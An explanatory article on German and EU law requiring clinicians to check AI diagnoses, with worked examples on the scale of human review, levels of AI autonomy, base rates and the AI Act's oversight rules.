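# Must a doctor check every AI diagnosis? Legal requirements and how far human review can scale

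## What it means for a clinician to check an AI diagnosis

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can mark a suspicious spot on an X-ray, estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, and propose a diagnosis after a typed conversation about symptoms. In Germany and most other countries, such a system may help with a diagnosis but may not issue one on its own. A clinician (a doctor or another health professional with the necessary licence) has to check the result and take responsibility for it. Both "check" and "diagnosis" can mean several things, and a specific example makes it easier to see which meanings matter.

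*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a chat program that Google researchers built and tested with actors playing patients. The patient types in symptoms, and the program asks about the complaint, past illnesses and medicines. It then lists diseases that might fit and asks further questions to tell them apart. At the end it gives the patient a summary to correct, but not its conclusions. The researchers ruled out "individualized medical advice", meaning a diagnosis for that particular person or a recommendation of treatment, tests or referrals. Since worried patients will ask for such advice, a separate program screens every reply before the patient sees it.

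After g-AMIE chats with a patient, it writes a case note and a draft message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. A doctor opens both on one screen, next to the full transcript, makes any necessary edits, and then either signs the message or opts for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the doctor signs. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight because the doctor can do it at any time after the chat ends. It is a form of case-by-case review, in which a clinician looks at each AI result and approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect.

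A doctor can easily check AI diagnoses for ten patients. If each review took five minutes, a hypothetical figure, ten cases would take 50 minutes. A million would take about 83,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for fifty doctors. The software can handle the extra patients by running on more computers, but reviewing their diagnoses takes more doctors. The reviewers must also stay alert for errors scattered among many correct drafts that look just like them. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, a doctor reviewing ten will probably see no errors, while a million drafts would include 10,000 wrong ones among 990,000 correct ones.

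### What the clinician has to check

How hard an AI result is to check depends a good deal on what the software reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes detection software from diagnostic software in its 2022 guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices*. Detection software directs the clinician's attention to a part of an image that may be abnormal. Diagnostic software also gives a likelihood of disease, or names the disease, its severity or its stage. FDA's example of diagnostic software is a program that marks nodules on a lung scan and adds the probability that each one is malignant.

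A radiologist can easily check a mark that the software has placed on an image by looking at the spot and judging whether it is a nodule or a blood vessel that resembles one. To find a nodule the software missed, the radiologist must search the whole image, just as they would without the software.

A doctor with one patient cannot verify a risk score. If the program gives a nodule a 12 percent chance of being cancer, neither a harmless nor a malignant result proves the score wrong. Only a long record can show that the scores are off, because about 12 of every 100 nodules scored at 12 percent should prove malignant. The doctor can still have good grounds to set the score aside, for example if the nodule looks the same on an old scan.

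Conversational systems tend to produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. The doctor compares the list with what they know about the patient, and has to consider diagnoses that are missing from it as well as those on it.

A finished diagnosis that is ready to send to the patient requires the most checking. g-AMIE drafts a message with a diagnosis and a plan, both based on a history that the doctor did not take. If g-AMIE never asked about a recent long flight, the transcript won't include one, and the doctor has to notice that the question is missing.

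FDA separates triage software from all of these, using the term for software that reduces or eliminates some part of the care a clinician now gives. Such software can indicate that nobody needs to look at an image, in which case its output determines whether a clinician checks the image at all.

### How the clinician can check it

A clinician's check depends partly on when she sees the software's output. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance on how to test detection software, distinguishes two ways of reading an image. In sequential reading, the clinician reads the image alone before seeing the software's marks. In concurrent reading, the marks are available the whole time. Sequential reading gives her an opinion of her own to compare with the software's result, but she has to do a full reading and then review the marks as well. Concurrent reading can save time, but she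 never finds out what she would have seen without the marks.

The term "second reader" can mean either software or a person. The FDA refers to software "for second reader use", where the software is the second reader. In European breast screening, the second reader is usually a person, because two doctors assess each image independently, which is called double reading.

In a third arrangement, as with g-AMIE, the clinician decides afterwards whether to approve the software's work. The software does everything from the first question to the draft before she gets involved. She can still form her own view from the transcript before looking at the proposed diagnosis, but the screen doesn't require this, since it shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side.

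A clinician can also supervise the AI's conversations live without approving its diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a related Google system talk to 100 patients of a Boston clinic in the days before an urgent care appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, and nobody approved the list first. A physician followed every chat live over a shared screen and could stop it if, for instance, the patient became distressed or the conversation threatened to cause clinical harm. The physician went over any errors with the patient straight afterwards. A different doctor treated the patient and received the transcript before the visit. Live supervision makes sense as a safeguard for a first trial with patients, but in routine use it would take more physician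 time than approving diagnoses afterwards, because a physician has to follow each conversation in full.

Finally, in selective review, clinicians check only some cases, chosen by a rule, by a risk score or at random. Random checks are useful for estimating the error rate but do little to protect patients. Suppose doctors check 10,000 of the million drafts in the earlier example, where one in a hundred is wrong. If they recognise the errors they see, they will find about 100, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but about 9,900 wrong drafts will still go out.

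A good risk score can help doctors spend their time where it is most needed. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) classifies the ways screening programmes have combined software with double reading. The software can replace one of the two doctors, usually with another doctor to settle disagreements. It can simply show marks while the doctors read. Or it can triage, so that its score determines how many doctors read an image. In some triage designs, no doctor reads the low-scoring images.

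Engineers use three terms for these differences, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026). A human in the loop is someone without whose participation the system cannot function, often because they must give authorisation. A human on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself and may step in. A human over the loop sets the system's goals and limits. The doctor who signs g-AMIE's message is in the loop because the AI's result has no effect until she acts, while the physician who watched the chats in Boston was on the loop.

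Most proposals to drop case-by-case review would replace it with system-level supervision, in which people monitor the AI through samples, statistics and incident reports instead of approving each result. They may notice that a program began to miss more tumours after a hospital bought new scanners, a pattern that a doctor looking at one image could hardly detect. But they will notice it only after some patients have already had the wrong result.

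### Five levels of autonomy

The terms "AI-assisted" and "autonomous" are too coarse to sort all these arrangements. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a finer scale with five levels, A0 to A4. The examples in the table are illustrative, and all concern a patient with palpitations.

| Level | Name | Example |
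|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The program finds the guideline on palpitations and the patient's old heart tracings for the doctor to read. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It ranks the likely causes. The doctor decides on one and writes the diagnosis. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the diagnosis, the referral and the message to the patient. Nothing leaves the practice until the doctor authorises it. |
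| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It tells patients with a normal tracing and no warning signs that it found no rhythm disorder, and passes everyone else to a doctor. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It follows the patient for months, orders tests, revises the diagnosis and changes the treatment as results come in. |

The boundaries between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3 matter most. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation of each one before release. They call the second boundary the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the software acts without anyone authorising the particular case at the time.

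A rule against AI diagnosing alone, such as the German one, prohibits AI from crossing the delegation boundary. It allows very capable software at A1 and A2, even software that does nearly all the work. It prohibits autonomous AI, meaning a system whose result takes effect for a patient without a clinician approving that case. This includes the modest A3 example in the table, even though that program only issues all-clears. An all-clear is also a result, and a patient who receives one may not see a doctor about the matter again.

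Each level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. By that logic, g-AMIE's questioning of patients is at roughly A3, since no doctor approves each question, while its diagnoses stay at A2. The American Medical Association, the US doctors' organisation, also starts with the task. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its non-binding framework of October 2026 has clinicians first identify the clinical function that an AI performs, then weigh the evidence and the risk, and then define what the AI may do and under what oversight.

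Liu and Liu's levels are a proposal, and they want independent tests of whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. A2 poses a particular problem because the level depends on permission, meaning who may release the action and whether someone has authorised this case. The software's influence on the decision is part of the description but does not set the level. A doctor who signs four hundred drafts a day without reading them therefore keeps the system at A2 on paper, while the patients get what they would have got at A3. The word "informed" in Liu and Liu's requirement is meant to exclude this, but no one can tell from a log of signatures whether the doctor read anything.

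### Why most alarms are false when a disease is rare

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the software errs and whether it misses disease or reports disease that is not there. A single accuracy figure does not separate these two kinds of error. In a group where 5 people in 1,000 have cancer, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 99.5 percent of the time but misses every cancer.

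Doctors therefore use two figures. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test identifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it identifies as healthy. A third figure, prevalence, describes the group being tested and is the share of its members who have the disease. In European programmes that screen women for breast cancer every two years, Sossavi and colleagues put the typical prevalence at 0.5 percent. For example, an AI program might check 1,000 such women with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, both chosen for easy arithmetic.

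| | Alarm | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No cancer | 50 | 945 | 995 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The program raises 54 alarms and 50 of them are false. It makes a mistake with only one healthy woman in twenty, but there are 199 healthy women for every one with cancer, and a small share of a very large group outnumbers a large share of a tiny one. In general the share of alarms that are true is

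sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

which here comes to about 7 percent. Now take the same program to a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. It finds 160 of them and raises 40 false alarms, so four alarms in five are true. The software is the same and only the patients have changed.

Checking the program's alarms is a different job from checking its all-clears. In the screening group, a reviewer who checks only the alarms has 54 images to look at and should overrule the program on most of them. To find the one missed cancer, she has to go through 946 all-clears, 945 of which are correct. At the same rates, screening a million women would produce about 54,000 alarms, and 1,000 missed cancers among 946,000 all-clears.

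Many programs produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold detects more people who are ill but also flags more who are healthy. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe a program at one threshold, and a manufacturer or hospital can raise one and lower the other by changing the threshold, without changing the software's underlying ability to distinguish ill people from healthy ones.

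Prevalence also affects tests of reviewers. Because cancers are rare in screening, researchers often add cases of disease to a test set. FDA permits this but warns that it will probably change how readers perform compared with everyday practice. If half the images in such a test show cancer, about 94 percent of the alarms from the program in the table are correct, so a radiologist taking the test has good reason to trust them, even though most of the alarms she would see in the screening clinic are false.

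## Why an AI system may not diagnose alone in Germany

No German law explicitly prohibits an AI system from diagnosing. In early 2026, Jürgen Schröder told doctors that no legal norm prohibits the use of AI in their practices. Schröder heads the legal department for contract doctors at the KBV, the national association of doctors who treat patients under statutory health insurance. Heise online's *AI may assist* reports that he added that doctors may not transfer medical decisions to AI. They must check its results and bear ultimate responsibility for them.

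His colleague Philipp Stachwitz, the KBV's head of digitalisation, gave repeat prescriptions as an example. Software can work out from the dose and the date of the last prescription whether a patient is due for a new one, but a doctor has to make the final decision. On Liu and Liu's scale this is level A2, human-confirmed execution.

The KBV cannot make law, and its position is its interpretation of several laws taken together. One limits who may diagnose, and others set the care patients can expect, determine whom insurers pay, and regulate remote treatment. Each has gaps, some of which matter a good deal for AI.

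### Who may establish an illness

The most basic of these laws is the *Heilpraktikergesetz* (1939), published by the federal justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz. Section 1 defines Heilkunde, the practice of healing, as any activity carried out professionally or commercially to establish, heal or relieve illnesses, suffering or bodily damage in human beings. Because the definition includes the word "establish", a person who only diagnoses patients and never treats them also practises Heilkunde. Anyone who does this without a medical licence needs a permit. Under section 5, a person who practises Heilkunde with neither risks up to a year in prison or a fine.

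The words "professionally or commercially" exclude a neighbour who looks at a rash and thinks it is shingles. The courts have narrowed the definition further. According to a Bavarian administrative rule that summarises their case law, *Erfordernis der Erlaubnis*, an activity counts as Heilkunde only if its aim, method and nature mean that it is generally considered to require medical knowledge. A pharmacist's assistant who reads a customer's temperature off a thermometer is therefore not practising Heilkunde, but working out which disease the customer has from a cough, a fever and a recent journey does require medical knowledge.

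None of this gives doctors a general monopoly on diagnosis. The health lawyer Hahn explains in *Ein Arzt ist ein Arzt ist ein Arzt* that the medical licence mainly protects a professional title and the work that people do under it. Heilpraktiker, who hold a permit instead of a medical licence, may also practise Heilkunde. But only licensed dentists may practise dentistry, and since 2004 that has excluded even doctors.

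Before the permit requirement, the trade code of 1869 let anyone treat the sick, and a licence did little more than entitle its holder to use the title of doctor. Hahn cites a 1909 judgment in which the highest court of the time explained that the public should be free to seek healing from whomever it liked. The 1939 act ended that freedom. The regional medical chamber Ärztekammer Nordrhein (2016) classes the act as hazard-prevention law, meant to keep unqualified people from endangering patients.

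The German rule requires a qualified human, usually but not always a doctor. A Heilpraktiker who uses a diagnostic program and takes responsibility for the result complies with the 1939 act, at least outside the areas that other laws reserve for doctors.

### Can software or its operator practise?

A program cannot get a permit. The ordinance that implements the 1939 act excludes applicants who are under 25 or have not completed basic schooling, and these conditions make sense only for people. A program cannot go to prison either, but it is harder to say whether the company that runs it practises Heilkunde without a permit.

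There is a good argument that a company offering AI diagnoses is itself practising medicine, since it earns money from an activity aimed at identifying illnesses. If it hired unlicensed people to diagnose callers in a call centre, those people would plainly be practising medicine, and replacing them with a computer does not in itself reduce the danger to patients. Because the act is meant to prevent such dangers, it would be odd if a company could avoid it by automating the work.

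The opposing argument is that the penalty applies to whoever "practises" Heilkunde, and nobody at the company examines anyone or forms a view about a particular patient. The publisher of a medical handbook doesn't practise Heilkunde when a reader looks up her symptoms, nor does the maker of a home test for an infection. Article 103 of the German constitution also bars courts from applying a criminal provision beyond its wording, even when the result would be sensible. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so a prosecutor would have to charge a particular manager.

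The comparison with a handbook weakens as the service becomes more like a consultation. A handbook's reader decides which description fits her, whereas a chatbot asks her questions and makes that decision itself. But the act was written when only people could do this, and its text does not settle the point.

The law is much clearer for statutory insurance. Hauck (2024), in *KI in der GKV aus rechtlicher Sicht*, concludes that "Dr. KI" (Dr. AI) plainly cannot join the providers whom the insurers pay under current law. The statute determines who may be a provider, and nobody can add a new legal person to the list by private arrangement. Under section 15 of Book Five of the Social Code, doctors and dentists provide medical and dental treatment. Other people may assist only if the doctor or dentist orders their help and takes responsibility for it. Pilot projects may depart from this, but only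 in favour of other natural persons.

This rule still allows doctors to use machines. Hauck notes that when a doctor's staff use an X-ray device under her supervision, the law attributes the service to her. An AI program can have the same status as the X-ray device, provided that a licensed person takes responsibility for the result. There is also an economic condition: insurers may not pay for AI that makes a treatment more expensive without promising an improvement that matters to patients. A program that neither saves the doctor time nor improves the diagnosis is unlikely to meet that condition.

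Insurance law governs only what insurers pay for. A company that charges patients directly does not need to be on the list, so its legal position depends on the open question under the 1939 act.

### The standard of care

A licence determines who may diagnose, but not how carefully they must do it. Sections 630a and following of the Civil Code, in force since 2013, govern the contract between a patient and whoever promises the treatment, and they require the treatment to meet the generally recognised professional standards of the time. According to Hahn, the legislature wrote "those who treat" instead of "doctors" so that the rules would also cover psychotherapists, midwives, physiotherapists and Heilpraktiker. The party that promises treatment can also be a company, such as a hospital company.

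If it is unclear whether someone else may perform a service, the provider must perform it in person. A doctor may use instruments and helpers, but a patient who goes to her for a diagnosis is entitled to her judgement. This is one reason the KBV holds that she may not transfer the decision.

The Civil Code lets the two sides agree on a different standard, so on its own it would not rule out a contract for a cheap diagnosis by software alone. The 1939 act partly fills this gap, because a patient's agreement does not replace a licence or a permit.

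A doctor is liable only for harm that results from carelessness or intent, not for every wrong diagnosis. Suppose a man with chest pain answers a program's questions, none of which is about recent long flights, and the program drafts the diagnosis "strained muscle". The doctor approves the draft without noticing the omission, so nobody tests for a blood clot in the lung, and the man collapses two days later.

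Normally the patient has to prove both that the doctor made a mistake and that the mistake caused the harm. Causation is often harder to prove, because the patient might have collapsed anyway. German courts are fairly lenient with doctors who misjudge the evidence they have, but stricter with those who fail to gather evidence they need. Under section 630h, if a doctor omits a necessary test that would probably have shown something that called for action, and ignoring such a result would have been a gross error, the court presumes that the omission caused the harm unless the doctor proves otherwise. A doctor who works from an AI's transcript is particularly exposed to this risk because she did not choose the questions.

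If the doctor met the required standard and could not have spotted the error, she owes the patient no damages. The patient may have a claim against the manufacturer under product liability law.

The Civil Code also requires someone with the necessary training to explain an intervention to the patient orally before the patient consents. Hauck takes this to mean a personal conversation that no computer can replace. A chatbot could prepare a patient for the conversation before a biopsy, but a trained person would still have to hold it.

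### Treatment at a distance

Doctors have professional duties in addition to their contractual ones. The German Medical Association drafts a model professional code, and the state medical chambers turn it into binding rules for their members. Until 2018, the model code prohibited doctors from treating a patient exclusively by telephone, video or text. Under Section 7, personal contact is still the norm, but doctors may now treat patients exclusively by these means in individual cases. Remote treatment must be medically justifiable, the doctor must take the necessary care in gathering findings, advising, treating and keeping records, and the patient must be told what is different about being treated only remotely.

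This affects asynchronous review of the kind tested with g-AMIE, in which a doctor signs a diagnosis based on a transcript, without having seen the patient. She has to judge both whether the diagnosis is right and whether a transcript is enough to tell. A transcript may well be enough to establish whether a patient's hay fever has returned, but it probably isn't enough for abdominal pain that needs a physical examination, even if the AI's suggestion looks sensible.

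The remote treatment rule binds doctors, so it cannot stop a software company that has none from offering diagnoses. A company that wants to comply might look for doctors in other countries. Their right to treat patients in Germany depends on whether they come from inside or outside the European Economic Area, according to a paper on telemedicine by the law firm SKW Schwarz.

### The plausibility check

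German professional practice calls for a plausibility check, in which the doctor tests whether the AI's recommendation makes sense for the patient. She does not have to repeat all of the AI's work, but she compares its recommendation with the patient's history, examination and earlier findings, and considers what else could explain them. If the AI reports pneumonia in a patient with no fever, no cough and an identical shadow on last year's scan, she has reason to doubt it. In Hauck's view, a specialist has to examine every diagnosis an AI proposes, both because of liability and because the patient's care would otherwise fall below the required standard.

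*Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a collection on AI in medicine from the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer), includes a 2021 statement by the association's central ethics commission on software that supports clinical decisions. The commission holds that doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis, the decision to treat and the treatment. But it warns that the individual doctor must not carry the whole burden. It gives a central role to the people responsible for approving such systems and putting them into use, who must ensure that doctors and patients can rely on them.

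The warning is sensible because a plausibility check can detect only some kinds of error. A doctor can see that a diagnosis contradicts the patient's history, but not that a program does badly on images from a particular scanner. Such errors have to be found by testing before the hospital buys the program, or through statistics afterwards.

The doctor has to check an AI system's result more closely if the system doesn't explain it. If a program returns only "high risk", she has no reasoning to examine and has to rely more heavily on her own assessment of the patient. This extra checking uses up some of the time the system was meant to save.

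Hauck goes further and excludes any system that is a mere black box to its user. He argues that if the doctor cannot explain what part the AI plays in the decision, the patient cannot validly consent and the treatment becomes a gamble. Hauck asks only that the patient understand in outline how the AI enters into the decision. This is narrower than a literal ban on black boxes, which could exclude a lot of image-recognition software, since even its developers often cannot say why it flagged one shadow and not another. A radiologist can tell a patient that software marks possible nodules and that she then looks at each one herself, without knowing how the software arrived at its marks.

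The doctor must also be allowed to use the tool. Schröder warned doctors that ChatGPT and similar freely available systems may not be used to support treatment because they are not approved as medical devices. Checking the output carefully doesn't make this use permissible. The restriction doesn't apply to general research that involves no particular patient.

The standard of care can also require doctors to use AI. It follows what the profession recognises at the time, so a system that has proved itself can become part of the standard. A doctor who then refuses to use the system may breach her duty, though the same provision can forbid her to rely on it blindly.

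### Reading first without the software, then with it

German law already requires both a doctor and software to be used in lung cancer screening. A regulation in force since 1 July 2024 permits screening of heavy smokers with low-dose computed tomography (CT), a form of X-ray imaging that shows the lungs in thin slices. It belongs to radiation protection law because screening with X-rays is illegal in Germany unless a regulation allows it. Section 5 requires a radiologist to read each scan first without detection software and then with it (Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, 2024).

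This is sequential reading, and it is more demanding than a plausibility check. The responsible ministry, BMUV, gives its reasons in the *Bekanntmachung der Begründung zur Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024). It wanted the doctor to read the scan first, without influence from the software, and the software then to point out areas she might have missed, so that each could make up for the other's errors.

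If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious after both steps, the assessment ends. If she finds something that needs an early repeat scan or a prompt investigation, a second radiologist reads the scan independently, also first without the software and then with it. The two then assess the scan together. The second radiologist must work at an institution that specialises in lung cancer and, from the second year on, must read at least 400 screening scans a year, twice the minimum for the first.

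The ministry also argues that one radiologist is enough for a normal scan because the doctor and software together perform so well that a second doctor is unnecessary, and leaving the second doctor out saves scarce capacity. In German breast screening, by contrast, two doctors read every image. The lung regulation never lets software replace the only doctor, but for normal scans the software does much of what a second doctor might otherwise have done. If both the first radiologist and the software miss a cancer, nobody else will look at that scan.

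The ministry put the first reading at about five minutes, including both steps. It expected about 30 percent of scans to need the extra procedure, which takes another fifteen minutes of doctors' time: five for the other radiologist's reading and five for each of the two in the joint assessment. On average this comes to

5 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.5 minutes per scan.

The ministry expected about 52,000 scans a year while patients had to pay for them themselves, which would take radiologists around 8,300 hours. It estimated that about 5.5 million people might qualify. If all of them had a scan each year, the same procedure would take about 870,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 500 radiologists. Far fewer people will come, but the ministry said it could not reliably predict how many would once insurers paid.

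Statutory insurance has covered lung cancer screening since 1 April 2026 for people aged 50 to 75 at increased risk from long-term smoking, according to *Lungenkrebs-Screening* by the regional doctors' association KVBW. The G-BA (2025), the committee that decides which treatments statutory insurance covers, voted in June 2025 to include the screening. Eight months is too short to judge how many cancers the programme finds or misses.

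It may remain hard to tell whether the required first reading without software helps. The regulation requires statistics on how many people are examined and how many findings need a repeat scan or an investigation, but not on how often radiologists changed their minds because of the software or rejected its marks. It also sets no minimum time for the reading without software, so a hurried radiologist could glance at the scan and wait for the marks. IQWiG, the official institute for assessing medical benefits, is comparing AI-supported reading in lung screening with reading by radiologists alone. A supplementary part of the project looks at lung images read by AI without a radiologist.

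### A chatbot that names the illness

Suppose a company charges patients in Germany 20 euros for a diagnosis from a chatbot. A woman writes that for two days she has had a burning pain when urinating. The chatbot asks her a few questions, then tells her that she has a bladder infection. The table compares this service with one in which a doctor has to approve the diagnosis before the woman sees it.

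| Rule | Chatbot alone | A doctor approves each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Heilpraktikergesetz | Nobody involved has a licence or permit. Managers risk prosecution, but a court could decide that the act does not cover them. | The doctor's licence covers the diagnosis. |
| Standard of care in the Civil Code | The service falls short for as long as the recognised standard includes a doctor's judgement. | The service can meet the standard if the doctor checks properly. |
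| Statutory insurance | Insurers may not pay. | Insurers may pay if the doctor belongs to the system and the service is on the list of benefits. |
| Remote treatment rule | The rule does not bind a company without doctors. | The doctor must decide whether a chat is enough for this patient. |

Device law and data protection law apply to both versions. Hauck adds that the law on advertising medical services is an obstacle to treatment by AI alone.

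A doctor who reviews the draft properly might notice that the chatbot never asked about fever or back pain, either of which could mean that the infection has reached the kidneys. She would then ask the woman about these symptoms or send her to a practice for a urine test. If the doctor simply approves the draft, the woman gets the same answer as she would have from the chatbot alone, except that she could now sue the doctor.

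The company could instead employ a Heilpraktiker, which the 1939 act allows, but the insurers will not pay. The Infection Protection Act also allows only doctors to diagnose sexually transmitted infections, which are one possible cause of burning pain. A Heilpraktiker who accepts patients with unexplained symptoms cannot know beforehand which of them have a disease her permit does not cover.

Writing "for information only" under the chat window would probably not exempt the company from these rules if the chatbot then tells the woman which illness she has, because the definition of Heilkunde depends on what the chatbot does. The company would face less legal risk with a program that explains bladder infections in general, or one that, like g-AMIE, gives its proposed diagnosis only to a doctor, who decides what to tell the patient.

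The law is hardest to enforce against a doctor who signs hundreds of AI-drafted diagnoses without reading them. Because she is licensed, the service looks lawful from outside. She breaches her duty of care every time, but a patient whose diagnosis happens to be right has suffered no harm and has no claim. A court will usually examine how she reviews the drafts only after a wrong diagnosis has injured a patient and that patient has sued. The professional chamber could act earlier, but only if it learned of the practice.

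### Plans for digital initial assessment

German patients may soon use software more often before they see a doctor. In 2026 the federal health minister, Nina Warken, presented a draft law on data and digital innovation in health care. The news site netzpolitik.org published the draft and describes it in *Gesetzentwurf*. Under the draft, people with statutory insurance are to have access to a standardised initial assessment through the app for their electronic patient record by 1 February 2028. If the assessment finds that they need treatment, they could book an appointment in the app.

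According to the news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalisierung*, patients can already click through such questions with the appointment service that the doctors' associations run under the number 116 117. The KBV welcomed the plan to build on that service. The scale could change a great deal. About 70 million of the 74 million people with statutory insurance have an electronic record, although only around four million had the digital identity that lets them access it, for example on a smartphone.

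An initial assessment sorts patients by urgency. It does not have to name a disease, and it can use a fixed list of questions and rules instead of AI. This makes it easier to reconcile with the rule against diagnosis by software. But the assessment may conclude that a patient needs no appointment, without a doctor having seen the case. For someone with an early heart attack and unusual symptoms, that advice would be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis.

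The doctors' association Freie Ärzteschaft attacks the plan in *App statt Arzt*, partly for this reason. It expects that patients will have to answer perhaps 30 questions and that the app might then tell them to stay at home. It also says the assessment will be compulsory, but this is its own reading of the draft. The news agency's report describes an additional function of the app that leads patients to an appointment if they need one.

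In June, the head of Gematik, the national agency for digital health, spoke in favour of involving doctors in the assessment, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitale Ersteinschätzung* (2026). By October the dispute had largely shifted to the insurers' role. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitale Versorgung* (2026) reports that doctors warned against letting insurers control appointments. n-tv's *Hausärzte sehen "Dammbruch" in geplantem Digitalgesetz* (2026) reported on 22 October that the general practitioners' association feared insurers could see patients' most intimate data, and it still described the law as planned.

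## What European Union law requires

German professional law regulates who may diagnose. European Union (EU) law mostly leaves that to the member states and regulates the software and its use instead. Device law determines whether a company may sell a diagnostic program. The AI Act sets out how people must be able to supervise the program, and data protection law limits the decisions a machine may take about a person without human involvement. Liability law determines when the manufacturer must pay for harm. Of these, only data protection law comes close to requiring a human decision in each case.

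### Permission to sell a diagnostic program

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The manufacturer states this intended purpose on the label, in the instructions and advertising, and in the clinical evaluation, which collects the evidence that the device works.

Two companies could sell identical code for chest X-rays, one to mark suspicious areas for a radiologist and the other to report normal images without a radiologist. These are legally different devices. The second company has to show that patients are safe when nobody looks at the image, and a study of radiologists working with the software would not show that.

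A hospital that buys the first program and uses it like the second might need a certificate of its own, because under Article 16 anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A general chatbot is not a medical device if its maker doesn't offer it for medical purposes, even if thousands of people describe their symptoms to it every day.

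Classification rule 11 sorts medical software by risk. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that software providing information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is currently in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put many diagnostic programs in class III, because missing almost any disease can occasionally be fatal. In practice, manufacturers and authorities also consider how serious the patient's situation usually is and how much the decision depends on the software.

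For programs in class IIa or higher, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a state authority. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management and technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. Once certified, the manufacturer may attach the CE mark and sell the program throughout the EU. The notified body then audits the manufacturer regularly, but it never checks individual patients' diagnoses.

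The regulation does not forbid autonomous diagnostic devices. Rule 11 refers to information "used to take decisions", so one could argue that its drafters had a human decision-maker in mind. But rule 22 covers devices that treat patients on the basis of their own diagnosis, and gives automated external defibrillators as an example. A defibrillator analyses an unconscious person's heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed, and the passer-by who attached the pads cannot check the result. The regulation permits such devices, but puts them in class III, the highest risk class.

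Member states may not block the sale of CE-marked devices that comply with the regulation, but they can restrict who uses them. Article 1 leaves national health care law intact, including rules that only certain professionals may use certain devices. Germany therefore couldn't block the sale of a certified all-clear program for chest X-rays, but it can require a doctor to approve each all-clear. Companies already sell programs of this kind in Europe, and a German practice that buys one still has to meet the German standard of care.

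### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some AI systems outright and, among those it allows, sets the strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, according to *AI based medical devices* (Shaverdov, Volkwein and Grau, 2026). Under rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, this currently applies to nearly all diagnostic AI.

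Article 14 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its results correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The manufacturer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it, though, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

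These requirements do not oblige a doctor to approve every case. The legislature wrote such a rule for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a watch list. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but it contains no similar rule for diagnoses.

The best argument for a stricter reading is that supervisors must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", which nobody can do if an all-clear goes straight to the patient. But Article 14 also allows supervisors to reverse an output, which can happen afterwards, and the measures it requires depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer of an autonomous program could plausibly comply by combining random checks, automatic referral of unusual images to a radiologist,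 and a procedure for recalling patients. It would have to show that these measures are enough even though a missed tumour may go unnoticed for a year.

Article 26 binds the "deployer", here the hospital or practice that uses the system. It must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system's operation, keep its logs and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues conclude in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that hospitals should start training their staff well before the deadline. They cite an EU study in which only 26 percent of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

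If a hospital gives one doctor 400 AI-drafted diagnoses to approve in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Even if she is highly competent, the hospital has arguably failed to give her the support that Article 26 of the AI Act requires. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and an authority could impose it before any patient was harmed. Article 26 also leaves duties under national law in place, so a German doctor couldn't defend an unchecked diagnosis by pointing out that the AI Act doesn't require a check.

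### The postponement to 2028

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. Until then, hospitals have a much weaker duty under Article 4 to support their staff's understanding of AI, and under the amended text they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

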